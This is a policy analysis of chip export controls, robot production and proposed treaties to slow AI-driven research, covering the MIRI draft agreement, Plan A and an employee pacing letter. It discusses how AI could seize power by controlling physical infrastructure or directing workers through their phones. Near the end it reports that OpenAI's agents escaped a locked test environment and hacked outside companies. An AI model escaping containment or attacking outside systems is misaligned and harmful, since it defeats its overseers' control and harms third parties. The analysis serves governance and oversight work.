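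China's objection is that tracking features could become backdoors. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 chip could be used to track users or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed. A year later, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China opposed adding three export control measures to the annual American defence bill.

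Allied buyers may also hesitate to buy the chips. CSIS compares the proposal to the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying partly because of American control through its software. It also compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US plan for government access to encrypted communications that helped foreign competitors sell alternatives. These are only analogies, and buyers who want the fastest AI chips have few alternatives. The Chip Security Act also does not require a remote off switch, which would give buyers a much stronger reason to refuse.

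The Chip Security Act is not yet law. By October the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate version had got only as far as committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In mid-November Congress was considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed to attach three export bills. The most prominent, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not released the final defence package by 4 December, so the Chip Security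 Act's location requirement could still change or be dropped.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Supporters of the controls point to China's small share of computing power. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Epoch AI's median estimate is that all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had about as much computing power as one American company, xAI.

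Smuggled chips are also scattered. According to financing filings described by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. A company can use chips from many such sources to serve customers, but it would struggle to combine them for one large training run.

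Critics of the controls cite the progress of Chinese models. CSIS says that DeepSeek built competitive models with chips bought before the bans, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware, and concludes that controls can delay Chinese AI but not decisively block it. IFP's estimate that Chinese and openly released models are about eight months behind fits this view, but it doesn't show how large the gap would have been without controls, which nobody can observe directly.

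*Securing the AGI Laurel* offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one company to match the largest American training runs. A mixture of smuggled, modified and Chinese-made chips might be enough in the near term, but not once a frontier model needs millions of chips. On this view, the controls should matter more each year, as long as training runs keep growing and Chinese production doesn't catch up.

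Better estimates of China's total compute would help, but the existing ones are rough too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts a supply of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented foreign capacity, and separately estimates about 2.8 million from the workloads that Chinese companies run. The two researchers who produced these figures did not share them with each other beforehand, but ChinaTalk admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

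The controls may also have encouraged Chinese substitutes. CSIS says Beijing used them to justify large investments in the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and loosening the controls has not made it abandon that aim. After the United States lifted the H20 restriction, China restricted imports of the chip. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China in the eleven months after Washington allowed their export. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers and public money, but selling chips freely to China now might not take those away.

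### Refusing to sell is different from inspecting

Export controls don't need the consent of the country they target, so the United States could impose them on China in 2022 without negotiating, and it has changed them many times since. But because China hasn't agreed to the controls, American officials have no right to enter a Chinese data centre and count the chips. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers can advertise them fairly openly and local police have no reason to stop them.

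An agreement that both governments accepted would change this. Chinese authorities would have a duty to look for undeclared chips, customs services could compare records, and inspectors could visit sites. The smuggling record is therefore a poor predictor of how many chips would escape under such an agreement. Fewer might escape because the buyer's government would be helping, or more might escape if that government decided to cheat, since a state could hide chips better than a drone distributor could.

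The enforcement record is a useful guide to what a chip registry needs. Inspectors should compare orders with the electricity available to the buyer, trace chips through resale and rental, and visit more than once. They also need to count chips soon after delivery. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, it was trying to account for more than two years of imports.

Frequent policy reversals would also be a problem for an agreement. The American position on selling the H20 changed twice in four months, and the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for about 18 months after the government stopped enforcing it. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt that an American promise to sell chips in return for inspections would outlast one administration.

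### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Controls on machines also need several countries to act together. The longest-running precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom had no treaty or inspectors. Its members, 17 by the end, agreed on the control lists by consensus, and each government enforced them itself.

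In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for making ship propellers, and the Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. Smoother propellers can make submarines quieter and harder to detect. The exporters described the equipment as simpler models that CoCom allowed, and the Japanese authorities approved the export. An employee of the trading company that handled the deal reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, by which time the machines were in a Leningrad shipyard.

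Experts still dispute how much harm the sale did, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived and other Western companies had sold similar equipment. But the case shows the risk of relying on a machine's size to control its export. These machines were enormous and needed the manufacturer's engineers to install them, yet they still reached the Soviet Union because the manufacturer took part in the deception. It took an insider to expose it, which supports Scher's choice to put whistleblowers first.

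A repeat is less likely with EUV machines because only ASML makes them, whereas CoCom had to watch many machine tool companies in many countries. More companies make other kinds of chipmaking equipment, so it matters more there that allies apply the same controls. If an American company stops selling a tool to China and a Japanese competitor doesn't, China still gets the tool and the American company loses the sale.

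The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, is weaker because Russia is a member, decisions need consensus, and each government makes its own licensing choices. The controls on chipmaking machines therefore depend on separate decisions by the US, Dutch and Japanese governments, any of which can relax its own controls.

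## Production and trade data: how robot manufacturing could be watched or slowed

Robot manufacturing has no enforcement record like the one for chips, because governments have restricted trade in robots and their parts for other reasons. The evidence consists of forecasts, production counts and the effects of those restrictions.

The most detailed forecast is Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough. They expect physical industry to expand in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. An AI might watch workers through the cameras and microphones of phones they wear and suggest better ways to do the job, while other AI systems plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better guidance would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again,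 a twelvefold increase that they round to about ten. The gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers until factories can build more factories without people. Machines in one plant would make parts for machines in another, so the network as a whole would reproduce, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because most existing equipment suits human bodies. The third stage would use machines on the scale of atoms, since small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones.

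Davidson and Hadshar expect this loop to start later than the software loop, because physical work is more varied than AI research and harder to automate. They also expect it to run more slowly at first. Robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, which is slower than AI software. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, but would need years to manufacture millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

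### The first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly robots could double their own number. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

The first divides the value of a factory's equipment and buildings by the value the factory adds each year. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would need about two years to reproduce that capital if it made nothing else. (The note labels these figures as billions and inverts the fraction in one table, but the result is right.) Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

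The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots also requires new factories, which usually take one or two years to build and would cost far more if rushed. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because the robot's price includes human planning and design that AI would replace.

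The paper's main text gives an estimate of "the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". The longer estimate seems safer because both methods use prices from an economy in which people still do much of the work, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years to double when demand for them was strong.

Growth could then accelerate. In other industries, costs have typically halved after production doubled between one and five times, and robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every three doublings, the first six doublings, a 64-fold increase, would take four and a half years instead of six.

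### Too slow, too fast, or in the wrong order

Some readers thought the note too cautious. Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks, as a guide to how fast machines could ever reproduce. These readers saw no reason to think that evolution had found the limit. They added that a very capable AI might skip large robots and use engineered organisms or molecular machines instead, in which case robot factories would be the wrong place to monitor.

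Others thought the note ignored basic economics, because factories need energy and raw materials, and a surge in demand would make both much more expensive. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages have never capped economic growth for long. One reader answered that for most of history, populations were close to the limit of how many people their land could feed.

A more exact objection is about energy. A solar-powered factory can't copy itself until its panels have produced as much energy as it took to make them, which takes around a year with today's panels. That is about as long as the estimated doubling time, so energy could limit growth from the start. The limit isn't a law of nature, though, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and can double in a few days.

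The most important objection to monitoring robot production is that robots may become common before highly capable AI arrives. Davidson and Hadshar assume the opposite order. If companies had already sold millions of robots that lacked only good software, an update could make them all useful at once, and a count of new robots would give no warning.

### Industrial robots today

The number of robots is currently growing far more slowly than in any of these scenarios. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, counts industrial robots, which are mostly programmable arms fixed in place. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number in use at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate the number would double in about eight years.

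| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots. It had 2,027,000 in use in 2024, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts that at about 4.5 times Japan's total, which implies roughly 450,000 robots in Japan. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025, so foreign companies still supplied 45%.

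The IFR forecasts 655,000 industrial robot installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. For the number in use to double in two years, factories would have to add about 2 million robots in the first year. The kind of loop Davidson and Hadshar describe would therefore stand out in these statistics, if it used industrial robots and their makers reported them.

### Humanoids and the distance to ten million

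The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a very small base. The market research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 new installations in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, 2026). Makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint's latest count, reported in Prime's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026).

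Few humanoid robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Just under 3,000, or 13%, went to manufacturing. Factories install about a hundred times as many industrial robots in six months.

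Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 for all of 2026. Going from 50,000 to ten million a year would take a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings.

| Pace of growth | Doubling time | Year in which output reaches ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at Counterpoint's 2026 forecast of 210% a year | 7 months | about 2031 |
| Growth matches IDC's forecast for 2030 and then continues | 1 year | about 2034 |
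| Growth matches solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | 2 years | about 2041 |

The middle row uses the research firm IDC's forecast that shipments will exceed 750,000 in 2030, reported in IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). IDC had just raised that figure by about half, which suggests the forecast is uncertain. The first row is the least likely to hold, because tripling output is much easier at 16,000 robots than at several million.

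If each robot could do the work of six people, as in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation, one year's output of ten million robots would match 60 million workers, several times the workforce of American manufacturing. No humanoid on sale comes close to doing the work of six people, so software matters at least as much as the number of robots.

Announced capacity far exceeds output. Tesla said in January 2026 that it would convert car production lines in California to make its Optimus robot, with an eventual target of a million a year, 20 times the world's expected output for 2026. The American start-up Figure designed its first production line for 12,000 a year. The Chinese company UBTECH raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. AgiBot, the largest maker, had produced 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot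 firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Factory plans can give years of notice, but many are also meant to attract investors.

### How much of the work robots already do

Robots have helped make robots for decades. The Japanese company Fanuc has used its own robots to assemble new ones since the early 2000s, sometimes leaving the line unattended for weeks. Counterpoint reports that Tesla and Figure plan humanoid production lines where robots would do some of the work.

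However, final assembly is only a small part of making a robot. People still mine and refine the metals, make many of the parts, build the factories and repair the machines. As long as some of that work needs people, the number of available workers limits how many robots can be made. If robots took over 90% of the labour behind each new robot, the same human workforce could make ten times as many. Growth would then slow until robots took over more of the remaining work.

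The most useful warning sign would therefore be the number of human working hours needed to make each robot, counted across the whole supply chain. The available statistics are much broader. China's metal and machinery industry, which should include most robot makers, installed 78,700 industrial robots in 2025, up 44%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Most of those robots probably make products other than robots. A government could ask robot makers and their main suppliers for their working hours, as some researchers propose asking AI companies how their staff spend their time.

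### Where the parts come from

A humanoid has dozens of joints. A typical joint contains an electric motor with strong magnets, a gear that turns the motor's fast rotation into slower, more forceful movement, and sensors that measure position or force. Some designs replace the gear with a precision screw that pushes and pulls the limb.

| Part | Main sources | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | China, Japan, Germany and others | Many firms, and large robot makers often build their own |
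| Rare-earth magnets | China makes roughly nine-tenths | By country |
| Precision gears | Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco in Japan, with growing Chinese competition | Formerly by firm, now loosening |
| Precision roller screws | A few European specialists and newer Chinese makers | Moderately, by firm |
| Sensors | Japan for camera chips, China for laser scanners, many countries for the rest | Varies by type |
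| Batteries | China makes most of the world's lithium-ion cells | By country |
| Onboard chips | Nvidia's Jetson modules are common, and some makers use Chinese chips or their own | By firm |

Chip production depends on particular companies, such as ASML and TSMC, that rivals can't yet replace. Robot production depends much more on one country, China. Its magnet makers are very hard to do without as a group, though no single one is indispensable, and Beijing can restrict them all with one rule. Washington's only comparable leverage over robots is through their onboard chips. That leverage is weaker than it looks because a robot needs far less computing power than a data centre, so older chips may be enough, and a robot with a good connection can run part of its software elsewhere.

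Robot makers can also avoid a specialised supplier by making the part themselves. Unitree, the second-largest humanoid maker, produces its own motors, gears, laser scanners and control chips, according to Counterpoint. No AI chip designer could replace TSMC by making its own chips. Rare-earth magnets are harder to avoid because motors without them are usually heavier or weaker, which matters a lot in a robot's arm or leg.

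Robot makers currently buy too few parts to show up in trade data. If a humanoid uses about 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, a typical estimate for a full-size model, 50,000 humanoids need 150 tonnes, while the world produces more than 200,000 tonnes. Ten million would need 30,000 tonnes, which would be easy to notice. Battery sales would reveal less, because ten million humanoids, at about 2 kilowatt-hours each, would use only around 2% of the lithium-ion batteries the world now makes each year, most of which go into cars. Magnet sales might therefore confirm that an expansion was under way, but they would be a poor early warning.

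### Counting robots and telling them apart

Industrial robots are counted better than most machines. The IFR collects figures from nearly all suppliers, directly or through national associations, and covers around 40 countries. But suppliers take part because they find the statistics useful, and a government that wanted to conceal its figures could tell its companies to stop reporting.

Counts of humanoids differ much more. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 and Counterpoint more than 22,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), while a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone had shipped over 30,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000. The highest count is more than one and a half times the lowest, even though nobody was trying to conceal anything.

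Part of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) puts UBTECH's 2025 sales at 1,079 "full-size" humanoids, meaning robots taller than 160 centimetres that are neither toys nor remote-controlled. Other counts include much smaller machines. One Chinese model costs less than $1,600 and is designed mainly for conversation, so it would not help build a factory.

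The gap between estimates for Tesla is more serious for monitoring. Counterpoint estimated that Tesla accounted for nearly 5% of 16,000 installations in 2025, or just under 800 robots. The research firm Omdia put it at 1% of about 13,000 shipments, or roughly 130, according to figures published by Robotics and Automation News (2026). Yet the two firms agree closely on AgiBot, at a little over 5,000. The Tesla estimates may differ because the company keeps robots for its own use, so they count as installed but not as sold. A company whose robots built more robots for its own factories would also keep them, on a larger scale. That is the loop a monitor most wants to find, and shipment figures would miss it, though they are the easiest to collect.

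Inspectors could deal with this by visiting factories, of which there are still fairly few. AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH together made about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that Chinese makers supplied more than 97% in the first half. But the leaders change quickly. UBTECH's share rose from 4.4% in the first half to 19.8% in the third quarter. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* counts more than 300 companies in the business, so production could move to one of the others if inspectors watched only today's leaders.

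From above, a robot plant looks like any other light factory. It needs no cooling towers or ultra-clean rooms, and a car or electronics plant can be converted to make robots. But an economy that doubled its robots every year would have to build factories, mines and power stations so fast that outsiders could easily see it in satellite images and electricity records. They could therefore tell that an industrial explosion had begun long before they could verify a limit on how many robots a country made.

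Deciding which robots are a concern is harder still, because the same arm can weld a car or assemble another arm, and the same humanoid can stack shelves or carry ammunition. The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list avoids the problem by covering only unusual robots, such as those made to handle explosives or withstand intense radiation. It therefore leaves out the ordinary factory robots that would build more factories.

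Rules based on how robots are used would fit the danger better than rules based on robot type. A government could require companies to register any site where robots make robots, chips or weapons, and exempt warehouses and theme parks. But robots are easy to move and reprogram, so inspectors would have to keep returning. The rules would also have to exclude many ordinary robots. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to the IFR, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

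### Trade controls so far

China has shown that restricting parts can disrupt manufacturers abroad. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Several carmakers outside China halted some production for lack of parts, and Elon Musk told investors that the rules were affecting Tesla's Optimus robot because Beijing wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. Exports recovered over the summer as officials issued more licences.

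Beijing's restriction on magnets took effect within weeks, much faster than a ban on chipmaking machines, because few manufacturers had large stocks. Applicants also had to tell Beijing who would use the magnets and for what. With that information, a licensing office could, in principle, notice a sudden rise in orders from robot makers and limit those sales without cutting off car companies.

However, only China can use this tool, and it restricts only robot makers in other countries, while Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids. The restriction has also encouraged alternative sources of supply. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and to support a new magnet factory due to open in 2028. In October 2025 China announced wider rules that would have applied to some foreign-made goods containing Chinese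 rare earths, much as American rules apply to chips made abroad. After talks with the United States, China suspended the new rules until November 2026 but left the April licensing in place.

In October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export catalogue, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The proposed bans include the core technology of AI models trained on sensitive national data, AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, and some designs for stacked AI chips.

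Robotics is not one of the draft's three sectors, though robot control software might still fall under the entries on AI models or agents, depending on the final wording. Even then, the catalogue governs technology transfer, so it would be more likely to affect a Chinese company that licensed its designs to a foreign factory than one that shipped finished robots. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes a similar distinction between transferring a model and letting foreigners use it as a service.

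The solar entries may matter more to an industrial explosion than they first appear to, because Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, not raw materials, to ultimately limit the number of robots. China's stated purpose is unrelated to limiting robots. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country. The catalogue is still a draft, although companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October.

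American policy has concentrated on imports. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imported robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, a procedure that allows the president to impose tariffs. Tariffs make foreign robots more expensive for American factories and encourage companies to build robots in the United States. They might shift production between countries, but they aren't designed to limit the total number of robots made worldwide.

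### AI capability and physical power

A limit on robots would probably come too late to restrain AI capability, because AI research can speed up without them and human workers are building today's fabs and data centres. Even a complete ban on humanoids this year would have almost no effect on the next few generations of AI models. A ban would have a larger effect only if further progress came to depend on building fabs and power stations faster than people could.

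Davidson and Hadshar argue that a country with a large lead in AI and robotics could soon gain a decisive military and economic advantage, and that many of the ways AI might seize power depend on it controlling new physical infrastructure. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and Will MacAskill, adds that having twice a rival's economic output might be worth 30 years of technological advantage. They also discuss whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the industrial race.

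These arguments are compatible. A very capable AI without robots could still do research, attack computer networks and persuade people, but it would depend on people to build and repair things. Limiting robots would help preserve that dependence, and so some of people's ability to refuse. The protection would be incomplete because Davidson and Hadshar's first stage needs no new robots. An AI that directed millions of willing workers through their phones might raise output tenfold before robot counts looked unusual.

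The case for watching robots is also less certain than the case for chips, because it relies on a rough forecast about machines that can't yet do the work. But a basic register of robot factories would cost little while the industry is small, and several years of normal figures would make a sudden change easier to recognise. Limiting production would be much harder to arrange, and the limits would fall most heavily on China, which has the most robots and has put them at the centre of its economic plan for 2026 to 2030.

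## Proposed laws and agreements: which stage each would control

Researchers, AI company employees and legislators have proposed ways to slow the loop, ranging from an international treaty to a California bill. Nearly all of these would control AI research. The international proposals would also control chips, because a government that can't see inside a foreign laboratory may still be able to count the chips the laboratory uses.

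### A treaty on both chips and research

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task until someone can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could veto its decisions.

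The draft limits training by the number of operations a run performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

Some models from 2025 would exceed these limits. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

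To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so an illegal run on one unmonitored cluster would be too slow to be practical. Linking many small clusters together would be faster, but the draft also tries to prevent this by limiting their memory and the speed of the connections between them.

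Sixteen H100s are still enough for a lot of research. About half of the improvements in Barnett's catalogue would have been possible with eight. The draft therefore also bans research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and checks on whether permitted training runs use unfamiliar methods.

### Why MIRI's authors want both halves

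Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but think that limits on chips would fail without one. They use the estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year, or 81-fold over four years. To keep capability from rising over those four years, the coalition would have to lower the threshold for its training ban from 10<sup>24</sup> operations to about 10<sup>22</sup>, and its limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100-equivalents to about a fifth of one. Some gaming computers have more computing power than that. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

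Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get no warning of such a jump. An approach to AI unlike today's might also need far fewer chips from the start.

A research ban without limits on chips would fail because companies could keep improving their models by applying known methods to much larger training runs.

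The argument is sound within its scope, but the draft is already somewhat out of date. It was meant to stop AI development before AI could automate AI research, and it warns that once such AI exists, governments must control how people use it as well as how they train it. Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. The draft would let Anthropic keep running Claude. The research ban would presumably cover forbidden work by Claude, but enforcing it would require monitoring how people use existing models, which the draft predicts would be more invasive.

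The draft also leaves the chips in place, so a country that withdrew could quickly start a large training run. If governments had dismantled the chips and fabs, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using today's AI. If a country broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means.

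### Plan A: count the chips and publish the research

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, also begins with a US-Chinese agreement to account for chips, but it would make frontier research public and let it continue under a shared limit on capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, sets out four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely, and make progress reversible in case the agreement collapses.

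The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could enter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, gives its estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI tracked down a far smaller share using only public information. Governments could also demand sales records and send inspectors, but the estimate depends on both governments doing this well.

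The missing 1.5% of 40 million H100-equivalents would be 600,000, which could perform nearly 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in three months, about 2,000 times MIRI's limit. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Its rivals would have about 65 times as many chips, but they would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reached the level of the best human experts, while the hidden project continued. The hidden project could also read everyone else's published research.

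According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology should take one or two years to build. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. The schedule looks optimistic. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist and core work on inspection is either not started or not on track. Yet Plan A allows only about three years to go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

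Publishing the research would make the rules easier to enforce. A METR researcher writes in Planned Obsolescence that when METR assessed AI companies' risks, it had to choose its questions in advance and justify each one, so it was unlikely to discover problems it hadn't thought of. If the research were public, experts at rival companies could spot a forbidden practice themselves.

Companies would lose very valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The METR researcher expects governments to settle for less, with auditors who see more than the public does.

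Plan A also lets both countries keep building chips, which could speed up a renewed race if the agreement collapsed. To prevent this, each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or build its new data centres where the other could easily reach them. The United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the agreement failed, each owner would destroy its own chips to keep the other from seizing them. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because both governments would have to spend enormous sums on equipment and then be ready to destroy it during a crisis.

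The two plans also differ on how long a halt should last. MIRI's plan would halt for as long as necessary. The AI Futures Project worries that a long halt would give the agreement more years in which to break down (as Gan's model also suggests) and hidden projects more time and better hardware. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and he cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

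### What one country could do first

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He suggests, as one option, fixing the split of computing power at 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development. He would prefer that companies automate their own jobs last.

An 80/20 split would directly slow research that depends on experiments, but the computing allowed for research would still grow with a company's total. If a company now gives half of its computing to research, the rule would reduce that share to a fifth, a cut of 60%. If the company's total then grew 2.6-fold in a year, at the same rate as the world's stock, research would have slightly more computing than it had before the rule, though less than it would have had without it. The rule would also require reliable figures on how companies divide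 their computing, and Anthropic dropped the check of that division from METR's review.

Another domestic rule would require researchers to use older AI models for a time. In Gan's model, this could backfire if a rival kept racing.

### The employees' letter

The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is much less specific. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the letter asks for preparation, not a slowdown now. Its signatures rose from 1,224 to 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) listed some of the best-known names, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

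The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training because of the incident. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

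The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is a standard problem in game theory. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone just loses its position, and one that races while the others slow down can gain. A promise to slow down therefore means little unless someone can check it and punish a breach, and the letter relies on tools that don't yet exist for both.

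Some politicians took up the idea quickly. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey backed the letter on 4 August (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). An agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so the companies would probably want the government's approval first.

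### IFP's version of pacing

IFP replied to the letter in August with its narrower, threshold-based version of pacing and 23 recommendations, most of them steps to prepare for that pacing. Under these recommendations, Congress would require companies to disclose more about automated research and give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The government would also help develop verification technology and improve defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

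IFP wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, to extend the United States' lead and give it more time to manage the risks. Within the United States, it wants more electricity and data centres. Its plan would use controls on chip fabrication mainly to slow other countries, while the limits on American companies would apply to AI research.

IFP leaves open where the thresholds should be, which activities to cover, whether the government should influence where the resources go, and how much time there is to decide. The time may be short, since leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and a simple METR forecast has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

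Moving computing power from risky research to other uses, rather than switching it off, keeps the chips earning money and lets people get more use out of existing AI. But a company could cheat by quickly moving the chips back to research, without needing any new equipment, so inspectors would have to monitor how it used them continuously.

### Bills in Congress and California

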